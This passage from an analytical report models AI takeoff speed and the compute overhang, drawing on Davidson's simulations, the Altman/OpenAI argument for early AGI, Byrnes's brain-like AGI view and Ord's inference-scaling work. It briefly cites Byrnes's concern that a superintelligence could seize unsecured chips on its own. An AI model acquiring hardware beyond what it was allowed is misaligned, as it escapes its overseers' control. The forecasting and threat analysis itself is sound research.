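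A low training requirement would still bring AI sooner in this model. How fast AI improves after that depends mostly on "research taste", meaning how good AI is at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each advance comes sooner than the last, and the fastest simulated takeoffs last months. If it doesn't, progress can stall until developers get more compute.

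## Why an earlier arrival also means less hardware

The fifth step of the argument is that the owner of a newly trained AI can start a great many copies as soon as training ends. The number of copies depends partly on the date, because if a low training requirement brings AGI forward by five years, the world will have had five fewer years to make chips to run it on.

On the day the largest run meets the requirement, it has used a share f of the compute stock W for d seconds:

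T = f × W × d

Rearranging this for W and putting the result into N = a × W / r gives:

N = (a / f) × T / (d × r)

We derived this combination ourselves; it is not a published result. The first factor, a / f, is the amount of hardware the owner can use to run copies divided by the amount used for training. The second, T / (d × r), is the number of copies the training hardware can run.

Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of copies the training computers can run grows with the square root of T, so lowering T 100-fold cuts that number tenfold. But a smaller run may also need a smaller share of the world's chips, f, which raises a / f. The lower requirement therefore gives more copies on the first day only if f falls more than tenfold.

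The table uses the settings in Davidson's spreadsheet, which give 7.7 million copies on the computers that did a 10²⁸ FLOP training run and 77 million on those that did a 10³⁰ FLOP run. The table assumes that the owner can use 10% of the world's chips to run the new model.

| Training share, f | Copies if T = 10²⁸ FLOP | Copies if T = 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 770 million | 7.7 billion |
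| 1% | 77 million | 770 million |
| 10% | 7.7 million | 77 million |

A 10³⁰ FLOP training run on 10% of the world's chips leads to 77 million copies of the AI, the same number as a 10²⁸ FLOP run on 1%. If the smaller run uses less than 1% of the world's chips, the AI that is easier to train starts with more copies.

Each of these cells implies a different amount of hardware in the world, so developers can't choose freely among them. Today's chips can sustain about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in training, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run lasting 10⁷ seconds would use about 5% of them. For the same run to use only 0.1%, the world would need 50 times as many chips, which is about four years away if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. Companies racing to build AGI wouldn't wait four years to do a run they already had enough chips for, so the 0.1% cell makes sense only if something other than hardware had held them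 back.

### How much an early date costs

Under the Chinchilla rule, r grows with the square root of T, so for a fixed a and d, N is proportional to the square root of W / f. A later arrival therefore brings more copies as long as the world's stock of chips, W, grows faster than the training share, f.

The share of the compute stock used in leading training runs is currently growing about 1.7-fold a year, because the compute in those runs grows about 4.5-fold and the stock 2.6-fold. At those rates, each year of delay adds a little over 20% to the number of copies an AGI would start with, so one that arrived five years earlier would start with about a third as many. If the share levels off, as it does at around 10% in Davidson's simulations, each year of delay adds 60%.

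A delay can also reduce the number of copies. Once investors grasp what AI is worth, Davidson expects the training share to triple each year until it reaches its limit. That is slightly faster than the stock is growing, so the number of copies would fall by about 7% for each year of delay. The share can grow only 2- to 50-fold, and tripling every year would reach even the 50-fold limit in less than four years.

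These results assume that running costs rise with training compute. If a copy costs the same to run regardless of its training compute, as recent prices and estimates of compute per token suggest, then N is proportional to the stock, and arriving five years earlier would mean about 120 times fewer copies. So an early date probably reduces the runtime compute overhang, by between a modest amount and two orders of magnitude. The overhang is still large in absolute terms under either estimate, since tens of millions of workers is a very large workforce.

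T in these formulas is physical FLOP. If the training requirement is 100 times lower in effective compute, T falls by less than a factor of 100, because algorithms are less efficient at the earlier date.

### Requirements below 10²⁸ FLOP

At the bottom of the range, there might be too few copies to have much effect, which is why Davidson doubted that AGI trained with less than 10²⁸ FLOP (in 2020 algorithms) would greatly speed up research.

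The report gives no calculation for that threshold, but Davidson's best guess that running one copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s implies a similar one. After a 10²⁸ FLOP run lasting 10⁷ seconds, the training computers could run 100,000 copies. Davidson put the number of people working on software for leading AI systems in the tens of thousands, so 100,000 copies would multiply the research workforce several times over, less than the more than tenfold increase behind the forecast of superintelligence within a year.

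The table gives 7.7 million copies for a run of the same size because the spreadsheet assumes that each copy needs about 77 times less compute. Whether a low training requirement leaves too few copies therefore depends at least as much on r as on T. An AI that needed little compute to train but a lot to run would arrive early, but few copies could run.

The warning probably no longer applies to AI of the current kind. Leading systems were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP in late 2024, and at 12-fold growth a year they would have passed 10²⁸ during 2025, or even sooner if measured against 2020 algorithms rather than 2022 ones. No system can yet do all cognitive work, so the requirement for AI of this kind must be higher. It could still be much lower for AI that learns in a very different way.

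### Is sooner safer?

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the link between AGI's arrival date and the hardware available to defend building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he considered whether AGI would come soon or late and whether the takeoff that followed would be slow or fast. (Altman's takeoff, like Bostrom's, starts at AGI.) He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was soon and slow. They argued that an early AGI would make it easier for developers to coordinate, and that takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

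In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to write out the strongest version of this case, though neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted it. They conceded that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better, but argued that a slow takeoff is less likely after a long wait. Only a handful of companies led the field in 2023, all of them Western and most openly worried about the risks, and that might not last. The overhang was also plausibly smaller than it would be later, since new computing technology, a surge in investment or the end of a ban on large training runs could each suddenly add a lot of usable hardware.

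They concluded from this that a leading company might do well to use up any spare hardware now, even if that brought AGI closer, because a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can study powerful systems only once those systems exist, and governments tend to regulate what is already in use. Hadshar and Lintz listed whether the overhang grows or shrinks over time as one of the main points on which the case could fail. The formula suggests that it usually grows, which supports Altman's argument. But if running costs follow the square-root rule, a few years' delay changes the overhang only slightly, so arriving earlier would bring a small benefit compared with the years lost.

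Altman may not have meant the number of copies. One reader of *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggested that the phrase might refer to the room left for better algorithms after the first AGI, and thought this room would straightforwardly be smaller if AGI came sooner. That seems less straightforward, since an earlier AGI would use less refined algorithms, which would leave more room for improvement.

The most common objection to the strategy is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post pointed out that a company can hurry, but the technology mostly determines what happens next. The commenter imagined one world where hardware has a big effect on the speed of takeoff, and hurrying might raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 50%. In another, the technology allows a fast takeoff whatever the hardware, AI is hard to make safe, and hurrying might cut the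 chance from 1% to zero. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how an argument for hurrying can depend almost entirely on one premise about hardware.

### More chips, or a bigger share of them

In February 2024, a year after Altman's post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* argued that this contradicted the post. Even 1% of that sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would bring AGI closer and make takeoff faster.

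The formula supports the objection. Suppose AGI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and the world's stock of chips suddenly grows tenfold. A developer can then do the training run with a tenth of the share it would have needed, so AGI becomes feasible sooner. The same a also runs ten times as many copies, which adds to the overhang. If the developer instead gets AGI early by devoting a larger share of existing chips to training, f rises while W stays the same, so a / f falls and the overhang does not grow.

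OpenAI has since done a great deal of both. According to a later note on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, the company secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals during 2025. In February 2026, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that the world was not prepared (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*, 2026). Because the world's stock of AI chips has kept growing so fast, an AGI finished this month would have about eight times as much hardware to spread onto as one finished at the end of 2024. An early arrival therefore no longer implies as little hardware as it did in 2023.

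Readers of the article disagreed about whether speeding things up could ever make takeoff slower. One argued that it generally does, because the first AGI would have fewer easy gains left to make if capable AI were already in use throughout the economy, or if people had already built chip factories or nanotechnology.

Another replied with two thought experiments. If the next century's scientific and economic progress all happened tonight, AGI would exist tomorrow, and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and woke up where they left off, AGI would come 20 years later and takeoff would be no faster. So the effect of hurrying or waiting depends on the bottleneck, the last thing missing before dangerous AGI is possible. Progress on everything else can use up the other surpluses in advance, so that takeoff can go no faster than the bottleneck allows. Someone who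 thinks chips are the bottleneck should want to speed up almost anything except the supply of chips.

### If hardware is the last thing missing

In this case, developers already know roughly how to train AGI and are waiting until they can afford the training run. A low training requirement lets them afford it sooner, and the formula gives the number of copies. Because developers have been spending as much as they can on training, f is already fairly large when they succeed.

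Suppose the requirement is 10²⁸ physical FLOP and a company meets it today, using about 5% of the world's chips. If the company can then run the new model on 20% of the world's chips, which is roughly OpenAI's whole fleet, it can run about 31 million copies, using the spreadsheet's figure for compute per copy. If the requirement is instead 10³⁰ and training never takes more than 10% of the world's chips, the run has to wait about four years. By then, the same 20% share would run 154 million copies, about five times as many.

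So early arrival does make the start more gradual, as Shulman and Sandberg expected, but by far less than they thought, because even at the low end of the range, the training computers alone can now run millions of copies of the AI.

### If an idea is the last thing missing

If scaling up current methods will never produce AGI, chips will accumulate while researchers look for the missing idea, and the eventual training run could need only a tiny share of them.

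Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defends an extreme version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach AGI, but thinks an algorithm like the one in the human cortex could. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets, all with the same brain design. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes guesses that someone will find it, or something like it, in 5 to 25 years.

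Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could train such an AI from scratch and run it at human level and speed. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), explains the estimate for running it. The essay assumes that signals cross the connections between the brain's neurons 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second, the lower part of Carlsmith's range, and allows one FLOP per crossing, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes then argues that a program using the brain's methods directly would need much less than one that imitated every neuron, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate a pocket calculator's circuits doing so. The essay also estimates that the brain stores less than 100 billion bits of learned information, or about 12 gigabytes, which would fit on the card.

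At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, the 32 to 41 million H100-equivalents running today could support 320 to 410 million copies, which matches Byrnes's expectation that there will be enough chips for hundreds of millions. Byrnes gives Altman's argument little weight because, if an AGI needs so little hardware, the overhang is already enormous and hurrying can't prevent it.

Byrnes expects training to take about 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP based on the same essay's estimate for GPT-4. Ten H100s could do that in about three weeks, but afterwards they could run only 100 copies. The formula's second factor, which accounts for millions of copies of a language model, therefore contributes almost nothing here. Nearly all of the overhang comes from a / f, because ten chips are less than a millionth of the world's stock.

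Most of that hardware belongs to somebody else. A small research group would start with its own 100 copies and would have to rent, buy or steal chips to run more. A thousand H100s would run 10,000 copies for about $2,500 an hour, which a small company could afford for a while. Running 100 million copies would take ten million chips, more than OpenAI has. Byrnes worries less about the developers acquiring more chips than about the AI doing so, and lists chips that nobody has secured or bid up in price among the opportunities a superintelligence could exploit.

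Byrnes also guesses that going from an obscure research project to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years, and wouldn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. The first system to attract attention might appear only weeks before superintelligence, and tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to train such a system.

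### Replies from people who expect gradual progress

The longest comment on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new kind of AI may come and that it may end up far more efficient. But the commenter expects that someone will have a worse version before anyone has the complete algorithm, and that people will run that version on the largest clusters available and combine it with language models. The commenter also expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

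On this view, efficiency is the bottleneck. Training the first version might take 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take a long time. If running it were inefficient by the same factor, each copy would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and all the AI chips in the world could run only 320,000 to 410,000 copies. The surplus of runtime compute would then appear gradually, as researchers improved the algorithm.

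Byrnes answered a similar objection in 2023. He argued that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a university group or a start-up might well find the new algorithm first, and would probably try to get it to human level with the machines it had. Making the algorithm run across a giant data centre takes extra engineering that the group might never need.

They also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and the board game Go by playing against itself. Byrnes uses it as an analogy for an AI that takes a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and then very little to go far beyond. The commenter estimates that the second stage took 30 to 300 times more compute. That would seriously delay a system that already filled the largest cluster in the world, since the stock of chips takes between three and a half and six years to grow that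 much at present rates. But a system trained on ten H100s would need 3,000 even at the top of that range, and those rent for about $7,500 an hour. The same evidence therefore supports a gradual takeoff if f is large and an abrupt one if f is tiny.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they were added. Researchers who had found some of them should then already have something valuable. A third replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might find that it didn't work at all until the last part was in place.

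Existing chips might also run a very different AI algorithm badly. A commenter on the article about Altman's chip plans, who works on AI hardware, pointed out that manufacturers now design chips for the networks behind language models, with low-precision arithmetic and limited links between clusters. A poor fit would lower a considerably for a large system spread over many machines, but it's a weaker objection to Byrnes's scenario, in which each copy fits on one card.

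Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that even if AGI needs an idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, the wait may be short. Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that uses the time since the last such advance to estimate the time until the next, gives even odds of another within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went on scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat because they could quickly give a promising new method as much compute as it needed. That favours an abrupt start. But the essay also predicts that a new method will take over wherever language models stall and continue progress at the same rate, as earlier ones did, which favours a gradual one.

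Davidson, whose framework assumes that AGI will come from improving current methods, put about 6% on an abrupt arrival, meaning a jump of more than ten years' progress at once around the human level. Byrnes expects something close to such a jump. No experiment can settle this disagreement yet, because it is about an algorithm that nobody has found.

### The combinations each case allows

| Last thing missing | Early arrival | Late arrival |
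|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Many copies at once, but fewer than later; gradual if each copy is expensive to run | Usually more copies, possibly after years of partial automation |
| An idea that works almost as soon as someone finds it | Abrupt, because today's chips are already enough | The most abrupt of all |
| An idea that starts out inefficient | Gradual, because few copies can run at first | Gradual at first, but with more chips ready for each improvement |

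AGI could arrive both early and abruptly, as in the original argument, in two of these rows. In the hardware row, this requires copies that take little compute to run, and the combination is more extreme if AGI arrives while the training share is still small. The largest runs have already raised that share, leaving much less room for this effect. In the other row, an early and abrupt arrival requires only a lucky discovery in the next few years. The training requirement hardly affects the date there, since thousands of groups could already afford the run.

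A delay matters most in the second row. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years runs from about 2030 to 2050. Even if the world's stock of chips doubled only every two years, far more slowly than it does now, an idea found at the end of that range would have about 1,000 times as much hardware available as the same idea found at the beginning.

An arrival can also be late and smooth, despite Sandberg's doubts. The third row shows one way this could happen. The hardware row shows another, because if the highest estimates of the brain's computation are right, even a very large cluster could run few copies.

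## Trading training compute for running compute

This report has so far treated the training and running requirements as fixed, but developers can trade some of one for the other. A model trained with less compute may match a better one if it uses more compute on each problem, and extra training can produce a model that needs less compute to run. This matters for the overhang because the hardware that could run a great many copies of an AGI as soon as someone trains it could also be used earlier, to get more out of a model that isn't quite good enough.

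### Making up for less training

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as the use of extra computation after training to answer a particular question. The model can produce several answers, reason for longer, search through partial solutions or check its work.

The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

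1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

Those figures overstate the method's benefit. Someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, and hard for a business plan. Averages also mislead, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* explains. If a model solves half of its problems 10% of the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 5%, but it will never solve more than half of them, however many attempts it makes.

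Where checking works, the gains can be very large. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. A model 30 times bigger uses 30 times as much compute per token, so generating 100 answers with the small model takes about as much compute as generating three with the big one. Training the big model on the same text would have taken 30 times as much compute as training the small one.

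A model can also search, as the chess program Stockfish does. AlphaZero uses its neural network to evaluate the positions its moves could lead to and concentrates on the promising lines. It plays better when it examines more positions.

Reasoning systems use intermediate steps to break a problem into parts, notice mistakes and change approach. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that an ordinary model of similar size would have needed ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model on three sets of science and maths questions.

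### Paying more in training to run for less

Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This practice, known as overtraining, makes the opposite trade, using more training compute to reduce running compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one, does the same. Pruning removes parameters that contribute little.

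These methods combine well with repeated sampling, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. With a budget of 140 billion FLOP per token, a developer can run a 70-billion-parameter model once or a 7-billion-parameter model ten times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* estimates which model a developer should train if it knows its sampling budget in advance. Formulas fitted to 106 models favored a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule suggests, trained on much more text. Models trained this way for the paper beat models that followed the rule. However, they all had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks, and the formulas count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the result may not carry over to professional work.

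Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are moving in this direction, with model size halving about every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. Nobody knows how far this can go. Of the studies Ruiloba Portilla reviews, one went to 10,000 training tokens per parameter without a loss of quality, and another puts the smallest workable model at about 30% of the Chinchilla size. A third, by Huang and colleagues, found that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much text it is trained on, because the common tasks use up its capacity. That limit could matter a great deal for AGI, which has to do those tasks too.

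### The exchange rate

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade directly using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and then varied how many positions some of the 9 × 9 models examined before each move, from one to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut the compute used during play about 15-fold without weakening the player, until the search was down to a single position.

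Jones had expected running compute to be a poor substitute for training compute, because playing a game uses so much less compute than training does. Jones settled on the explanation that search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the model's play in every position it might meet.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces a 2023 comparison by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated how far each technique could go before it stopped working:

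| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of text to parameters | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers hard to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers easy to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Their rule of thumb was that a technique cuts either training or running compute by about a factor of ten and raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can combine techniques to go further, but not if both work in the same way, as overtraining and pruning do by reducing the number of parameters. The largest entry in the table applies to tasks with an automatic check, like writing code that must pass a test or finding a formal proof, and most jobs don't have one.

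According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more running compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more compute in the main stage of training.

In Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 data, current language models trade training compute for running compute at much the same rate. To score 70% on a set of difficult science questions, the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while the best of those trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is 14-fold, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to what Jones found for Hex.

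The comparison is rough because the groups contain models from different companies and dates, so they differ in more than training compute. The comparison also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and smaller models use less compute per token. If the models followed the Chinchilla rule, ten times more training compute would mean about three times as many parameters, and the models trained with less compute would need only about 4.5 times more FLOP.

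The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times more from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. In general, extra tokens helped the larger model most on the harder tests. When both are given more tokens, a small model may therefore catch up with a larger one on easy work but fall further behind on hard work.

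In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, extra thinking stopped raising scores beyond some number of tokens. Newer models generally reach that point at a higher number of tokens, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

### Twice the chips, four times the output

Epoch AI used the trade to show that AI has increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The argument needs only two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much work, and every tenfold increase in training compute replaces 10ᶜ-fold of running compute. If T is training compute and I is the total compute used to run the model, it follows that:

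Output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Epoch AI takes c to be about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Jones's result corresponds to about 1.2.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 10²⁶ to run it. If it doubles the running compute, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it doubles the training compute instead, it also gets twice the output, because the better model needs half as much compute for the same work. If it doubles both, output rises fourfold, or about 4.6-fold if c is 1.2 rather than 1.

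Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 times more training compute lets the training computers run only ten times as many copies of the model. But each copy is also better. By Epoch AI's formula, which measures the copies' total work against a fixed standard, output rises by a factor of 10,000.

This holds even if the trade works only over a limited range, because a company that increases training and running compute together keeps the ratio between them roughly constant and can stay within that range. But more training must eventually stop improving any given kind of work, because otherwise a company with enough chips could produce each token with less than one FLOP, which is impossible. Epoch AI also assumes that prices stay the same, although a large increase in AI output would probably lower them.

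Epoch AI also considers a toy economy in which AIs make the chips they run on. When c is 1, the growth rate doubles every time the stock of chips doubles. The model leaves out wear on chips and assumes that more workers always produce proportionally more. Epoch AI calls both simplifications unrealistic.

### Spending the surplus before AGI arrives

Davidson applied the trade to the overhang itself. With his best guesses (10³⁶ FLOP to train an AGI and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run one copy), most of the ten trillion copies that could run when training ended would be surplus. His worked example spends part of that surplus early:

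1. A developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, 100 times less than an AGI needs.
2. The developer has enough hardware to run 100 billion AGIs, if anyone had trained one. The computers that did the training would be enough, since 10³⁴ FLOP over 10⁷ seconds is 10²⁷ FLOP/s.
3. The developer runs the weaker model with 100 times more computation for each piece of work.
4. If that makes up for the missing training, the hardware does the work of a billion AGIs.

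Davidson introduces the last step with "perhaps", but it follows from Epoch AI's formula with c equal to 1.

The strategy would also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI argues that when training and running compute can be traded one for one, a developer should use about the same amount of each. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on running could use 10 on each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101. Davidson's case has the opposite imbalance, since running a billion AGIs for 10⁷ seconds takes 10³² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the 10³⁶ used to train them. With a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP and 100 times more thinking, training and running would each take 10³⁴ FLOP, reducing the total 50-fold. A developer who needed only a billion AGIs would have a strong reason not to wait for the larger training run.

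Davidson estimated that thinking for longer could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. This is consistent with his simulation, where thinking for longer brought full automation forward by about five years, because the effective compute of the largest run takes five years to grow 100-fold at 2.5-fold a year. At the faster 12-fold annual growth in the newer data, a 10- to 1,000-fold reduction brings the date forward by only one to three years.

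The simulation initially left the trade out. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft argued that developers would almost certainly make this trade, and that the results were so sensitive to it that Davidson should switch it on. Davidson had written that experiments supported a trade over a few orders of magnitude and that theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely, but the reviewer's own theoretical analysis put the limit at about three orders of magnitude. In the published study, this limit is the seventh most important input for takeoff speed.

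The summary's figure of ten trillion copies is hard to reconcile with a footnote in Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, which says that by the time someone has trained an AGI, the world is "not too far off" being able to run a billion of them. That is at least 10,000 times fewer, and it would leave hardly any surplus to use early. The ten trillion follows directly from Davidson's two guesses, but depends on both being right. If each copy needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the number would fall to a billion.

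### The price in copies

Bringing the date forward this way reduces the number of copies for two reasons. The developer has a smaller cluster, because the training run was smaller, and each copy takes more compute to run. If the developer cuts training compute by a factor of x, Epoch AI's formula implies that the training computers can do the work of x¹⁺ᶜ times fewer AGIs.

The table applies this to Davidson's ten trillion at three exchange rates. The even trade comes from the worked example, and the rate of 15 to 1 comes from Jones. The rate of 100 to 1 comes from another of Davidson's illustrations, in which a model with a tenth of the training gets 100 times the thinking time.

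| Size of the training run | 10 times more running compute per tenfold cut | 15 times more | 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 100 billion | about 65 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 1 billion | about 440 million | 10 million |
| 10³³ FLOP | 10 million | about 3 million | 10,000 |

A 1,000-fold cut in training compute is at the edge of what Davidson and the reviewer thought possible, and it uses up nearly all of the overhang. Full automation also requires enough copies, so the developer would have too few before reaching the limit of the trade. If a billion copies were enough, the training run could shrink by a factor of 100 at the even rate, or about 20 at the worst rate.

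The missing copies would come later. As the largest runs grew from 10³⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the models would need less and less extra thinking, and the work that the training computers could do would rise from that of a billion AGIs to that of ten trillion. At 2.5-fold a year, that would take five years, though AI's help with research would shorten it. So the trade makes human-level work available sooner and the increase in its quantity more gradual. (What such expensive early systems would mean for regulation is a question that Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, takes up.)

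All of this assumes that extra thinking can replace training on every cognitive task. The gpt-oss comparison suggests that this substitution works worst on hard tasks, which are the last to be automated. A developer who used the surplus compute early might automate most cognitive work years sooner but still need the full training run for the rest. Partial automation would arrive much earlier and full automation only a little earlier, so takeoff would last longer.

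A low training requirement leaves much less surplus compute to trade. With a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP and the same running compute per AGI, the training computers could run ten million AGIs. Cutting training compute tenfold would leave the equivalent of 100,000 AGIs at the even rate and about 65,000 at Jones's. At today's growth in effective compute, the developer would reach AGI about a year earlier.

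## What heavy inference does to the number of copies

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its scores on a hard maths exam. One showed scores rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed them rising with more compute per question. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) Toby Ord estimated that each covered a 100-fold range. By his estimate, using 100 times more compute per question raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

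Extra thinking reduces the overhang by raising the running requirement, r. If a model uses 3,000 tokens on a problem that would take a person 100, it has to produce 300 tokens a second to keep pace, instead of Davidson's 10. Its r is then 30 times higher, and the same chips can run a thirtieth as many copies.

A factor of 30 is realistic. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the non-reasoning model it was probably built from. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly better at any given answer length and taught it to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times longer. On three maths and science tests, the longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement.

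Parallel attempts raise r in the same way. If 16 copies try the same problem and the developer keeps the best answer, the work uses 16 times as much compute but takes no longer.

Agents work through long tasks by reading files, running programs and checking the results, and they call the model again at every step. Ord estimates that the number of tokens generated per task has grown about 100,000-fold since GPT-2. Most of that growth doesn't raise r, because the tasks have also become longer. GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by late 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a few hours. If "a few" means three in both cases, the tasks became 3,600 times longer, so the number of tokens generated per second of human work grew about 28-fold.

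### One per cent of the copies

In a February 2025 essay on inference scaling for Forethought, Ord worked out how this could affect the first human-level AI. If developers reach a given ability by using 100 times more inference on each task, the model can do only 1% as many tasks on its first day as a model that reached the same ability through training.

The table shows the effect on the 10²⁸ FLOP training run, whose computers could run 7.7 million ordinary copies. The last column gives the cost of one hour of work at human pace, assuming that the developer rents H100s at $2.50 an hour and that they sustain half their rated speed. At that speed, the cluster has two million H100s, and each runs nearly four ordinary copies.

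| Inference per task | Copies on the training computers | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7 million | $0.65 |
| 10 times more | 770,000 | $6.50 |
| 100 times more | 77,000 | $65 |
| 1,000 times more | 7,700 | $650 |

A developer with 20% of the world's chips, which could run 31 million ordinary copies, would have about 310,000 at 100 times the inference.

Ord's 1% is exact only if the better-trained model uses no more compute per token. The same essay gives a rule of thumb that 100 times more inference is worth about 25 times more training. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 25 times more training has five times as many parameters, so the same chips could run 1.5 million copies of it. The 77,000 copies using heavy inference are 5% of that.

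The price of the copies matters as well as their number. Earlier trends suggested that the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour. Their owner could then keep using the profits to rent more chips, like Company A in the argument about *Counting AGIs*. Ord pointed out that every tenfold increase in inference could raise the cost up to tenfold, which would slow that expansion. For a time, a human-level AI might even cost more than a person. Researchers could then study such systems, and politicians could see them at work, before the systems transformed the economy.

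In the table, that happens between 100 and 1,000 times more inference, since Ord puts the cost of a human software engineer at about $120 an hour. It could happen at a smaller multiple, because the $65 figure leaves out the memory limits that reduce real output several-fold. Davidson similarly noted in 2023 that an AGI workforce could at first be smaller than the human one because each copy took so much compute to run.

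In October 2025 GovAI, an AI policy research organization, published a revised version of Ord's argument. Ord kept the 1% and the claim about cost, but added that the same loss could instead mean slower copies. The developer could still start 7.7 million, but each would need to run continuously for about 33 days to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. Anthropic's Amodei had expected copies to work 10 to 100 times faster than people, and a 100-fold increase in thinking would at least cancel that advantage.

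The revision is more cautious about theft and regulation. In February Ord argued that heavy inference makes a model's parameters less worth stealing, since the thief would still have to pay to run it. In October he wrote that it makes them only "somewhat" less worth stealing, because a thief who wanted help with a biological weapon would need good answers to only a few questions and could afford a lot of thinking on each. He also changed a heading about "breaking" the rules that depend on training compute to one about complicating them. The revision adds that the gains from extra inference often level off. This limits how far heavy inference can shrink the first day's workforce, because beyond that point more thinking would reduce the number of copies without improving them.

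### Thinking during training

All of this concerns inference at deployment, the computation a model uses while it works for someone. Developers also use inference during training, which adds to T, but the finished model can still need little compute to run.

One way to do this is to have a model think at length to produce better training data for its successor. It can try many proofs or programs until a checker accepts one, or write many essays and put them through several rounds of editing, and the developer keeps only the best. Another way is to amplify a model's ability with extra computation, train a new model to imitate the result, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go like this:

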